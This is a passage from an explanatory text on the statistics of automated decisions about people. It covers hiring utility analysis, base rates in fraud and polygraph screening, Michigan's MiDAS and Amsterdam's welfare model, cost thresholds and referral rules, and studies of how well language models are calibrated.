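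*Compensatory versus multiple-hurdle selection simulation* works through an employer with 500 applicants for 100 jobs. It gives everyone a cognitive ability test, a structured interview, a measure of conscientiousness and a biodata questionnaire, at $1,000 per applicant. The combined score has a validity of .419, and one standard deviation of performance is worth $60,000 a year. The calculation is:

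100 × .419 × $60,000 × 1.40 = $3.52 million

After subtracting the $500,000 spent on testing, the employer gains about $3.02 million in one year, or about $30,000 for each person hired.

The validity at which the employer would only recover its costs follows from setting the gain to zero:

break-even r = $500,000 / (100 × $60,000 × 1.40) = .06

This is below .11, the validity under which the Department of Labor's guide describes a test as unlikely to be useful. Even an expensive procedure that barely distinguishes good applicants from bad ones can pay for itself if performance is worth a lot of money and the employer can be selective.

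### Profitable procedures that misjudge people

Suppose the same employer has 250 jobs for its 500 applicants, and half of the applicants are suitable. The mean standard score of those hired falls to 0.80, but the employer hires more people, so the gain rises to about $4.5 million. The procedure would misjudge about 180 of the 500 applicants (36%), including about 90 suitable people whom it would reject. If its validity were only .06, it would make the right decision 52% of the time and still cover its costs.

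The two results are compatible because the employer gains if the people it hires are better on average than a random group would be, even if it misjudges individual applicants. The formula also has no term for losses to the people rejected. When a suitable applicant loses out to someone slightly worse, the employer loses only that slight difference, but the applicant loses the job. Whether an employer should have to count the applicant's loss depends on whose losses should matter.

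Better prediction also affects money and accuracy differently. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) describe validity as "directly proportional" to the practical economic value of a selection method, which holds for the gain before costs. Doubling the validity (r) from .19 to .38 doubles that gain, but it raises the share of correct decisions only from 56% to 62% when half the applicants are suitable and half are accepted.

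Cheap software makes the break-even test even easier to pass. If an AI system could screen the 500 applicants for the 100 jobs at $1 per applicant, the break-even validity would be .00006, so practically any system that did better than chance would pass. The employer could even profit by switching to a less accurate system. Replacing the $1,000-per-applicant procedure with the $1 system would save $499,500, enough to make up for a fall in validity from .42 to .36.

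The simulation study has a similar result without any AI. Its second design gives everyone the three cheaper measures, for $100 per person, and interviews only the best quarter, at $900 each. The people hired perform slightly worse on average, at 0.57 standard deviations above the mean compared with 0.59 under the original design. But the cost falls from $500,000 to $162,500, and the net gain rises to $3.26 million. The original design did better in a smaller simulation with the same prices, so the ranking is not robust. The saving is certain, though, because the employer rejects 375 people without interviewing them.

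### Objections to utility analysis

These calculations are called utility analysis, and psychologists have argued about them for decades. One difficulty is that few employers know what a standard deviation of performance is worth. If output can be counted, as with transactions processed, they can price each unit. Otherwise they may ask managers what a good worker and a poor worker are worth and halve the difference, or use a rule of thumb such as 40% of salary. *Continuous and monetary utility* reports that the managers' estimates tend to be about 1.8 times as large as those from the 40% rule. If the $60,000 in the example were too high by that factor, the net gain would be $1.45 million.

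Comparing the procedure with random hiring is harder to defend, because hardly any employer hires at random. The formula is easy to adapt by replacing r with the new procedure's validity minus the old one's. If the employer in the example already used unstructured interviews with a validity of .19, the gain would fall from $3.02 million to about $1.42 million, assuming the old interviews cost nothing. Michael Sturman found in 2000 that using a realistic comparison reduced published estimates by 59% on average.

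Other corrections reduce the gain further, because the best applicants are more likely to turn down an offer, employees leave, profits are taxed, and money next year is worth less than money now. In 2001, Sturman applied a series of these corrections to one case, and about 8% of the original estimate remained.

The best-known dispute concerned the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service used to refer job seekers to employers. John Hunter estimated that choosing people by their scores would raise productivity by about $80 billion a year. *Evaluation of Economic Claims*, a 1989 review by a National Academies committee, changed every input to his calculation.

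| Input | Hunter | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | .50 | .20 |
| Standard deviation of performance, as a share of wages | 40% | 20% |
| Applicants placed | 1 in 10 | 1 in 6 |
| Mean standard score of those placed | 1.76 | 1.40 |
| Gain per worker, as a share of wages | 35% | 5.6% |

Using its own figures, the committee reduced the total to about $13 billion, and to less than $11 billion after discounting future gains. If nine out of ten applicants eventually found work somewhere, the gain would be only about $1.5 billion. The committee thought a figure between $1.5 billion and $10 billion was more plausible than Hunter's, but published the range reluctantly because it believed dollar figures gave the analysis false precision.

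The committee also objected to adding up employers' gains across a whole economy, because weak applicants rejected by one company look for work at another, and a company that hires a strong applicant takes that person away from the others. An economy gains from testing only if it puts people in jobs that suit them better. With the committee's preferred inputs, Hunter and Schmidt's models of job matching gave an estimated gain of about 1% of national output, although the committee thought the evidence behind those models was very thin. The same objection applies to an AI vendor that multiplies one client's savings by the number of employers in the country.

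Defenders of utility analysis can reply that an employer rarely needs to know the exact amount, only whether the procedure is worth buying. The break-even calculation can often show this despite poor data. In the example with 100 jobs, the procedure would pay for itself even if a standard deviation of performance were worth only $8,500, a seventh of the assumed value. This seems a good reply for the employer's purposes, but it doesn't help to set a standard for unaided decisions. If the procedure would be worth buying despite such large errors in the inputs, it would also be worth buying if it judged applicants very poorly.

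Estimates of a selection procedure's financial value may not persuade managers to adopt it. In 1994 Gary Latham and Glen Whyte found that managers thought less of a proposal to adopt a valid procedure when it came with such an estimate. Carson, Henderson and Becker (1998), in *Is utility really futile?*, suspected that the presentation had caused this, and failed to reproduce the effect in two studies with 145 and 186 participants. Macan, Lemming and Foster (2013), in *Utility analysis*, gave 185 managers a hypothetical proposal for a new test and varied the size of the estimated gain. The managers said they used the financial information, but the size of the estimate made no difference to their decisions.

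Supporters of the method have treated this mainly as a communication problem. *The Role of Utility Analysis in the Strategic Management of Organizations* concedes that the approach has not caught on widely, and blames researchers for neglecting the activities managers care about and presenting their results unpersuasively. Boudreau (1995), in *Future Utility Analysis Research*, argues for continuing the work but paying more attention to how managers think and to company strategy. But the managers' indifference to the amount may have been reasonable. Even if only 8% of the $3.02 million in the example were real, the employer would still be about $240,000 better off and would make the same choice.

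## Rare conditions and false accusations

In most of the hiring examples, half of the applicants were suitable. Benefit fraud, espionage and many diseases are far less common. In the table of 1,000 benefit claims, even a fairly accurate system was wrong about most of the people it flagged.

### Beating the base rate

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a test is useful only if it produces more correct decisions than relying on the base rate alone. For a rare condition, the test must therefore be right more often than clearing everyone would be. For most tests published in clinical psychology, they found it difficult or impossible to say whether the test met this standard.

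As in the fraud example, a test does so only if more than half of its flags are correct, which means:

sensitivity × base rate > (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)

A test with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity is as accurate as clearing everyone when the base rate is 5%. Below that rate, clearing everyone is more accurate than using the test, and above a base rate of 95%, flagging everyone is.

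The rule applies only when a missed case and a wrongful flag are equally bad. At a base rate of 1%, this test makes about 5.2 wrongful flags for each correct one, so it is worth using if missing a case does more than about five times as much harm as a wrongful flag. That is easy to believe when the missed case is a treatable cancer and the wrongful flag leads only to another scan. Unequal harms can also require a stricter rule. If accusing an honest claimant of fraud is nine times as bad as missing a dishonest one, it isn't enough for decisions to be more accurate than the base rate, and at least 90% of the accusations have to be right.

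### From the base rate to the predictive value

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the predictive value. The top line is the share of all people whom the test flags correctly, and the bottom line adds those it flags wrongly:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

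With a base rate of 1% and a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the share of flags that are correct is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), or 16%, and the other 84% are wrong.

The formula is easier to solve in the other direction when written in odds, meaning the number of people with the condition for each person without it:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

At a base rate of 1%, the odds before the test are 1 to 99. For 90% of flags to be right, the odds after a flag must be 9 to 1, so a flag has to multiply the odds by 891. If sensitivity stays at 95%, the false positive rate (1 − specificity) can be at most 0.95 / 891, or about 0.11%, which requires a specificity of about 99.9%. The system can therefore wrongly flag only about one honest person in 940, compared with one in 20 for the original test.

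| Base rate | Predictive value at 95% sensitivity and specificity | Specificity needed for 90% of flags to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 89.4% |
| 10% | 68% | 98.8% |
| 5% | 50% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 16% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 99.99% |

Better sensitivity is no substitute for better specificity. At a 1% base rate, a test that caught every case but still had a specificity of 95% would raise the predictive value only from 16% to 17%.

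A specificity of 99.9% is also hard to demonstrate. A tester would have to run about 2,800 honest cases through the system without one wrongful flag to be 95% confident that it met the standard in the 1% row. With only a few hundred cases, the tester can't distinguish a good enough system from one that would wrongly accuse several times as many people.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The best-known official study of this problem is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which examines the lie detector tests US agencies use to screen staff with access to secrets. It considers a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that includes 10 spies. It assumes the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and compares two possible cut-offs.

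| | Cut-off set to catch most spies | Cut-off set to spare loyal employees |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Predictive value | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Loyal employees failed for each spy caught | 200 | about 20 |
| Overall accuracy | 84.0% | 99.5% |

Neither version passes Meehl and Rosen's test, because letting everyone through would be 99.9% accurate. That is not a good reason to ignore spies, but it does show that an agency should take little comfort from 99.5% accuracy in a version that misses eight spies out of ten.

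The National Research Council considered a hypothetical polygraph test of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. Depending on the cut-off, 83% to 98% of those who failed would be guilty. The Council also calculated how many innocent people would be flagged for each guilty person caught. This number depended far more on the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty, than on the test's accuracy or the cut-off. It is about 1,000 times higher when one person in 1,000 is guilty than when one in two is. An agency therefore can't infer from a polygraph's success in criminal investigations that it will work for screening, where guilt is much rarer.

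These figures come from a simple statistical model, and the Council warned against taking them literally. It did expect any credible model to give results of the same order. It also thought 0.90 was too generous. All 57 studies it used to measure accuracy concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and it considered the polygraph almost certainly less accurate in screening, where the questions are vaguer.

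The Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on it to screen employees. It accepted that the test might deter some people from spying and prompt others to confess, but noted that these benefits depend on whether people believe in the polygraph, not on its accuracy. It said that if agencies used the test at all, a failed result should trigger a detailed investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee.

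Doctors also screen for rare conditions with imperfect tests, but according to the Council they usually have either a much more accurate test or a better second test to follow the first. Suppose everyone flagged at a base rate of 1% takes another test with 95% sensitivity and specificity, and the system acts only if both are positive. The predictive value rises from 16% to 78%, while sensitivity falls to 90%. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first, so repeating a test that is wrong about the same people each time adds nothing.

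### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find and punish fraud. MiDAS followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but it made many of its decisions entirely unaided. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, from a later lawsuit, describes how it reached them.

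MiDAS compared claimants' benefits with the wages employers reported. The agency asked employers for weekly wages, but if an employer gave only a quarterly total, MiDAS divided it equally among the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed $300 a week for the remaining eight. MiDAS would record her as earning $500 every week, including the eight in which she earned nothing, and flag her for hiding income.

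MiDAS then sent a questionnaire on whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to choose from. Anyone who didn't reply in time, 10 days online or 14 by post, was guilty by default. So was anyone who chose "I needed the money", or who answered that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, even if they denied any intention to deceive. Because the software searched six years of records, it sent questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming long ago, sometimes at addresses from which the post office had already returned mail. The emails to online users did not mention fraud.

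The woman in the example would have had to repay $2,400 plus a penalty of four times that amount, for a total of $12,000 before interest. If she didn't pay, the state could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

Michigan law required proof of an intentional falsehood, and MiDAS could not assess intent. Its default finding of fraud when a person missed the deadline to reply is especially weak evidence. If honest people miss the deadline as often as dishonest ones, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity) is 1, and a missing reply does not change the probability of fraud. Making the software faster or fixing its bugs would not have strengthened this evidence.

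### What the 93% measured

The error rate usually quoted for MiDAS, 93%, comes from a review that the agency carried out in 2016 after federal officials had raised concerns. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 53,633 cases were flagged as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Officials had re-examined only 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The Guardian described the 22,427 as cases in which the computer had determined that there was fraud, so the 93% doesn't cover findings in which staff took part.

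The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the rest. Its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives lower rates for a larger number of cases, excluding 4,955 that had already gone through appeals.

| Findings | Number reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-decided, reviewed in 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All computer-decided, as of August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
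| Started by the computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85% is the better figure for the unaided findings as a whole. Across both kinds, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%.

These figures are all shares of the people MiDAS accused, so the 93% error rate in the first batch does not apply to claimants as a whole. They correspond to a predictive value of 7% in the first batch and 15% for all the computer's findings. The reviewers looked only at people MiDAS had accused, so its sensitivity and specificity cannot be calculated from these figures.

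The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, and a few of those people may have been dishonest. The true share of wrongful accusations could therefore be somewhat below 85%, but given the size of the penalties, it would have to be far lower for the system to be defensible.

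It is less clear how many findings MiDAS made unaided. The August figures imply that the computer decided 64% of them, but the federal court cites the same agency's estimate that only about 14.8% had potentially resulted from "auto-adjudication". That term had no settled meaning. A staff member might open a case and type in a claimant's answers, and MiDAS would then issue the finding overnight.

Staff involvement did not solve the problem either. Employees could decide cases themselves, but they applied the same decision rules as the software. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 6,872 of the findings that had some staff involvement. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of these reversals to averaging wages over a quarter, a practice the US Department of Labor had since disallowed.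 An employee who works from the averaged figure does not provide a useful second test, because the mistake is already in the file.

The agency stopped the automated findings in August 2015. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) recounts that by then people had lost homes and cars, gone bankrupt or failed credit checks. In August 2017 the state was refunding more than $20.8 million. On 29 January 2024 a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement of a separate class action over the wider harm, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The state had accused almost 50,000 people, and Bridge Michigan put the class at about 3,200. An equal split would give each person in the class about $6,250 before any legal fees.

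### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid this kind of disaster. Its Smart Check model used machine learning to select welfare applications for investigation, and it could not reject anyone. But investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes. The city gave journalists the code and ran tests for them. The journalists published the results in 2025, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical details.

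The table shows the error rates of the city's original model. The sensitivities are calculated from the other published rates.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 59% |
| Specificity | 74% | 56% |
| Predictive value | 60% | 67% |

Judging from the rates, about half the people in these data deserved investigation, which helps explain the predictive value above 60%. The city had trained the model on past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". In ordinary use, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% is taken as the base rate and the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its predictive value falls to 11% for Dutch applicants and 9% for the others.

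That is probably too pessimistic. Everyone in the training data had already looked suspicious enough to be investigated, and ordinary honest applicants should be easier to clear. But the results were disappointing when the city tried the model on live applications in summer 2023, after adjusting it to reduce bias against migrants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model scored nearly 1,600 applications, flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants already found nothing wrong.

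Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low, which is unsurprising because the model was trained on data with a much higher base rate. Raising the cut-off would have reduced the wrongful flags, but the model would also have missed more of the applications that deserved investigation. That might not have fixed the bias, which had reversed, so the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. The city stopped the pilot that November.

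Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has kept its own model, which flags possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* assessment counts 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25. If nearly all of those claimants were honest and a model checked every one, each percentage-point drop in specificity would lead to about 14,000 more honest people being flagged. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* reports that the model is three times as effective as manual sampling at identifying high-risk claims. That may well justify using it to choose which claims investigators check first, but it does little to show whether a flag is good enough evidence to refuse someone money. If manual samples found a problem in 3% of claims, a model three times as effective would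 find one in 9% of the claims it flagged and be wrong about the other 91%.

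## Weighing the two errors and referring unclear cases

How likely fraud must be before a system may refuse someone depends on how bad it is to refuse an honest person compared with approving a fraudulent one. A short calculation converts that judgement into a minimum probability of fraud.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a system estimates a probability p that a claim is fraudulent. Call the cost of a wrongful adverse decision a and the cost of a wrongful favourable decision f. Refusing the claim is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × a. Paying it is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × f. Refusing is at least as good as paying when the first cost is no higher than the second, which rearranges to:

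p ≥ a / (a + f)

The right-hand side is the cost threshold. If refusing an honest claimant is ten times as bad as paying a dishonest one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

| How bad a wrongful adverse decision is, compared with a wrongful favourable one | Cost threshold |
|---|---|
| A tenth as bad | 9% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 67% |
| Five times as bad | 83% |
| Ten times as bad | 91% |
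| 100 times as bad | 99% |

Only the ratio between the costs of the two errors matters, so nobody has to assign a monetary value to either. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, notes that a cost can also be wasted time or the severity of an illness.

The ratio can also change from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to approve card payments. If it approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. If it refuses, it gains $20 if the payment is fraudulent and loses $20 from annoying the customer if it is legitimate. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud reaches 23%, but a $2,000 payment when it reaches only 3%. In decisions about people, the cost that varies is often a, since a missed benefit payment does more harm to a family without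 savings.

The cost of each error has to be measured against the result of the right decision. Suppose a bank loses 5 on each bad loan and earns 1 on each good one. It should refuse an applicant whose probability of default is at least 1/6, or 17%. If it counts the lost profit twice, once as a penalty for refusing a good customer and again as a gain from accepting one, the threshold rises to 29%. Elkan found costs measured from inconsistent starting points in a published German credit dataset. In that case the inconsistency distorts the bank's total losses but leaves the threshold at 1/6.

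The threshold applies to each decision separately, whereas a predictive value is an average. Suppose a system refuses 100 claims, of which 80 have a 99% probability of fraud and 20 have a 60% probability. The agency should have paid those 20, because 60% falls far short of the ten-to-one standard, even though the system's predictive value of 91% seems to meet it.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

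The calculation works only if the system is calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted outcome occurs. Of 100 claims given a 91% probability of fraud, about 91 should turn out to be fraudulent.

Calibration is different from the ability to tell fraudulent claims from honest ones. A system that scored every fraudulent claim at 60% and every honest one at 40% would separate them perfectly but never reach a 91% threshold. If a system instead gave every claim the base rate of fraud, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not help identify which claims were fraudulent.

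Overconfidence is harmful when one error is much worse than the other. If only 75 of the 100 claims scored at 91% are fraudulent, refusing them all wrongs 25 honest people. If refusing an honest claim is ten times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, that is a loss of 250 units, compared with 75 for paying all 100. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that systematic bias in either direction raises the expected loss, because an overconfident system acts too often and an underconfident one refers cases it could have handled. They also show that a good average can hide large errors. The accuracy implied by GPT-5-mini's willingness to act was 80% overall, close to its real accuracy of 78%. But the implied figure was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of Wikipedia comments.

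A calibrated system can lose its calibration when the base rate changes. In odds form, Elkan's correction multiplies the score's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides them by the old ones. In Amsterdam, the base rate fell from about 50% in the training data to about 7% in ordinary use, so a score of 91%, or odds of 10 to 1, would fall to odds of about 0.75 to 1, or 43%. An application that seemed to clear the threshold would more likely than not be fine. The correction assumes that only the base rate has changed, which was probably untrue in Amsterdam.

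If a system ranks cases well but its probabilities are inaccurate, its operator can choose a cut-off by testing several on cases with known answers. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, propose this for deciding which patients need emergency care. In their main set of 576 written cases, the leading models gave a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time, but most of the models they tested were poorly calibrated. A hospital could have doctors review a sample of local cases, state how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit, and adopt the cut-off whose errors on that sample do the least total harm. It would have to repeat this as its patients changed. An employer will find this much harder because it doesn't know how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

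### Whose costs count

An employer, an applicant and the public can use the same formula and reach different thresholds. Suppose interviewing an unsuitable applicant costs an employer £200, while losing a suitable one costs it only £50 because it has plenty of others. Its threshold is 50/250, so it would reject anyone with at least a 20% chance of being unsuitable. If a wrongful rejection costs the applicant £1,000 and the employer has to count that too, the threshold rises to 84%. The public's threshold probably lies in between, because the place often goes to another suitable applicant, in which case society loses less than the rejected person does.

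Law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that lopsided errors can be a sign that a decision-maker is serving its own interests. A principal-agent problem arises when someone who acts on another's behalf has different interests, and they regard public agencies, and companies in some settings, as agents of the public. A system may make many wrongful adverse decisions and few wrongful favourable ones because society wants that balance, but also because supervisors notice only the favourable mistakes or because every favourable decision costs the organisation money. An agency can also be biased the other way and approve too many people in order to avoid complaints.

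Cofone and Strandburg accept that some imbalance between the two errors is right. In criminal law, letting ten guilty people go free is considered better than punishing one innocent person, and refusing food stamps to a family that needs them is almost certainly worse than giving them to one that doesn't. They therefore see an unexplained imbalance as a reason to make the organisation justify it and disclose more about the system. They argue that publishing error rates gives away no trade secrets and doesn't help anyone cheat.

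This is a sensible first check if it uses rates, but counts would mislead. In the table of 1,000 benefit claims, wrongful refusals outnumber wrongful payments by 99 to 1 only because most claimants are honest. Treating one kind of error as ten times as bad as the other also does not require ten times as many of the less serious kind, as Cofone and Strandburg's reading of the criminal law maxim suggests. With strong enough evidence in every case, there would be few errors of either kind.

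The cut-off itself is more direct evidence of an organisation's priorities, because the formula also works backwards:

a / f = threshold / (1 − threshold)

An agency that refuses claims at a 60% probability of fraud is treating a wrongful refusal as only 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. In Michigan, about 15% of the computer's fraud findings were upheld on review. On that figure, the state acted as though missing a fraud were more than five times as bad as accusing an honest person. Probably no one there made that judgement, which is a good reason to require organisations to state how much worse they consider one error than the other before they switch a system on.

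An overall accuracy rate can also hide differences between groups. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a system that is 90% accurate overall, but 97% accurate for one group and 65% for another. They see especially strong reason for suspicion when the less accurate decisions affect people with little political influence.

### Irreversible decisions and appeals

A mistake that someone corrects within a week does less harm than a permanent one, so the cost of a wrongful adverse decision depends on what happens next:

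a = (share corrected × cost of a corrected mistake) + (share not corrected × cost of a permanent mistake)

Suppose we score the harm of a permanent wrongful refusal as 10, a corrected one as 1 and a wrongful payment as 1. If appeals correct 80% of wrongful refusals, the average harm of a wrongful refusal, a, is 2.8, and the threshold falls from 91% without appeals to 74%. With only 20% corrected, a is 8.2 and the threshold is still 89%. A right of appeal that few people use therefore doesn't justify a much lower threshold.

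How quickly errors are corrected also matters, since Michigan's refunds could not return a home or undo a bankruptcy. An agency could reduce the harm by continuing payments until an appeal is decided, so that most mistakes are corrected before they do damage. Likewise, if an agency can easily recover money it has wrongly paid, f is smaller, and the agency should need stronger evidence before refusing a claim.

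Cofone and Strandburg observe that members of powerful groups are more likely to complain or appeal, and that others often lack the resources to do so. The share of mistakes corrected therefore differs between groups, so a single threshold based on the average will be too low for people who rarely appeal. Appeals also make the organisation bear some of the consequences of its mistakes, and an employer that offers rejected applicants no appeal largely escapes them. But appeals are an incomplete measure of accuracy, because people who were wrongly paid have no reason to appeal.

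### Referring unclear cases

A system need not decide every case. It can refer some to a person or to another procedure, which also has a cost, d. The standard rule for when to do so is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, whose *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes it. The system should decide only when the expected cost of its better option is below d. For a fraud check, this gives two cut-offs:

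refuse if p > 1 − d/a

pay if p < d/f

refer if p is in between

When both errors have a weight of 1, the system refers every case in which p is between d and 1 − d. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where the system decides only if p is below 20% or above 80%.

Suppose a wrongful refusal does £10,000 of harm (a), a wrongful payment costs £1,000 (f) and a referral costs £200. The system should refuse a claim if the probability that it is invalid is above 98%, pay it if that probability is below 20%, and refer it in between. If a referral cost more than £909, the system should never refer a claim, because the better choice between paying and refusing has an expected cost of at most a × f / (a + f), or £909. The table applies these costs to 10,000 claims with calibrated probabilities.

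| Probability of fraud | Claims | Fraudulent | Expected cost of refusing one | Expected cost of paying one | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,400 | 94 | £9,900 | £10 | Pay |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | £7,000 | £300 | Refer |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | £2,000 | £800 | Refer |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | £100 | £990 | Refuse |

An agency could handle these claims in three ways.

| Policy | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful payments | Referrals | Total cost |
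|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse above 50% | 41 | 184 | 0 | £594,000 |
| Refuse above 91% | 1 | 344 | 0 | £354,000 |
| Refuse above 98%, pay below 20%, refer the rest | 1 | 94 | 500 | £204,000 |

Moving the cut-off from 50% to 91% lowers accuracy from 97.8% to 96.6% but saves £240,000. Referring 5% of the claims saves another £150,000.

The last saving assumes that the £200 covers everything, including the reviewer's mistakes. If the reviewer misjudges 10% of honest claims and 10% of fraudulent ones, referring a claim from the 80% group costs £480, which is still cheaper than paying it. Referring one from the 30% group costs £930, more than three times the cost of paying it, because most of these claimants are honest and the reviewer would wrongly refuse some of them. The reviewer's accuracy therefore affects which claims are worth referring.

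Referral may also harm some people more than others, as when an honest claimant waits weeks for money. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses a version of the rule that allows for this, for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty for asking is 1 if the instruction was clear and 2 if it was unsafe. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should act when the probability that it is clear is above 95%, refuse when it is below 40%, and ask otherwise.

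One way to get a probability from a language model is to ask it the same question ten times and count the answers. In Derner's tests, the answers were often unanimous, so the estimates bunched together and left few unclear cases for the rule to pick out. With two of the six model set-ups, a system that relied on the vote alone never carried out a clear instruction. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* argues that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes setting a separate cut-off for each class.

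### A test on donated kidneys

In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (October 2026), Pollack, Daillak and colleagues tested a form of referral on records of donated kidneys. In the United States, the organisation that recovers a kidney offers it to patients in order of priority. Some kidneys deteriorate before anyone accepts them, and in 2023 nearly 30% of those recovered were never transplanted. The organisation can place a kidney out of sequence, which may save it but passes over people higher on the list.

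The researchers' models predicted whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers judged it twice as bad to leave a hard-to-place kidney in the normal sequence as to take an easily placed one out of it. A kidney should therefore stay in sequence if its probability of early acceptance was at least 2/3.

The researchers used two models with readable rules to sort kidneys into groups by features such as the donor's kidney function. One was a decision tree, and the other was a set of 80 rules taken from a larger model. For each group, the researchers calculated a 99% confidence interval, a range meant to allow for chance in the data, for the share of kidneys accepted early. A model recommended an action only if the whole interval lay on one side of 2/3. The system followed a recommendation if both models made it, or if one made it and the other made no recommendation.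 It referred the kidney if the models' recommendations differed or if neither model made one.

On 21,574 kidneys that the researchers had kept back for testing, the system resolved 93.5% and referred 6.5%.

| Route | Kidneys | Share of all | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agreed | 17,121 | 79.4% | 84.9% |
| Only the decision tree recommended an action | 1,689 | 7.8% | 56.5% |
| Only the rule set recommended an action | 1,371 | 6.4% | 60.6% |
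| Referred | 1,393 | 6.5% | 70.4% |

The referred kidneys went to XGBoost, a more complex model, rather than to people. The 70.4% is XGBoost's accuracy, so the study doesn't show how well doctors would have handled these cases or how long they would have taken.

The most worrying result is for the 3,060 kidneys on which only one model made a recommendation. The system decided these cases without referral and was wrong about 42% of the time, compared with about 35% for XGBoost. Referring them too would have raised the referral rate to 20.6%.

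A narrow interval shows that the researchers know a group's average well, but they may still not know what will happen to one kidney. In one group, the interval for early acceptance ran from 49.9% to 66.3%, entirely below 2/3. The decision tree therefore recommended taking these kidneys out of sequence, although patients would probably have accepted more than half of them early. Either choice has a high expected loss, so Chow's rule would refer such cases if the loss from review were low enough. The kidney system refers a case when more data might change the decision, and an organisation that wants to avoid individual mistakes needs Chow's test as well.

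"Correct" here means that the system matched the past decisions of patients and their doctors, who may have been wrong to turn some kidneys down. The records don't show whether a refused kidney would have worked. Pollack and colleagues tried to address this by having an AI agent compare 113 of the learned rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of those eight involved acute kidney injury in the donor, which recent studies suggest need not shorten the life of the transplant. The researchers call the audit exploratory, and doctors have not yet confirmed its recommendations.

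### Whether language models act on their own probabilities

In October 2026, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether an organisation could tell a language model the costs of the two errors and let it apply the threshold. They gave six small open models from the Gemma and Qwen families 200 cases from 20 datasets in fields such as finance, medicine and education. They first asked each model for a probability based on the evidence alone. In a separate conversation, they added the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. One case concerned a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support cost 100 and failing to prevent a dropout cost 1,000, so a model should have recommended support at any probability of dropout above 9%.

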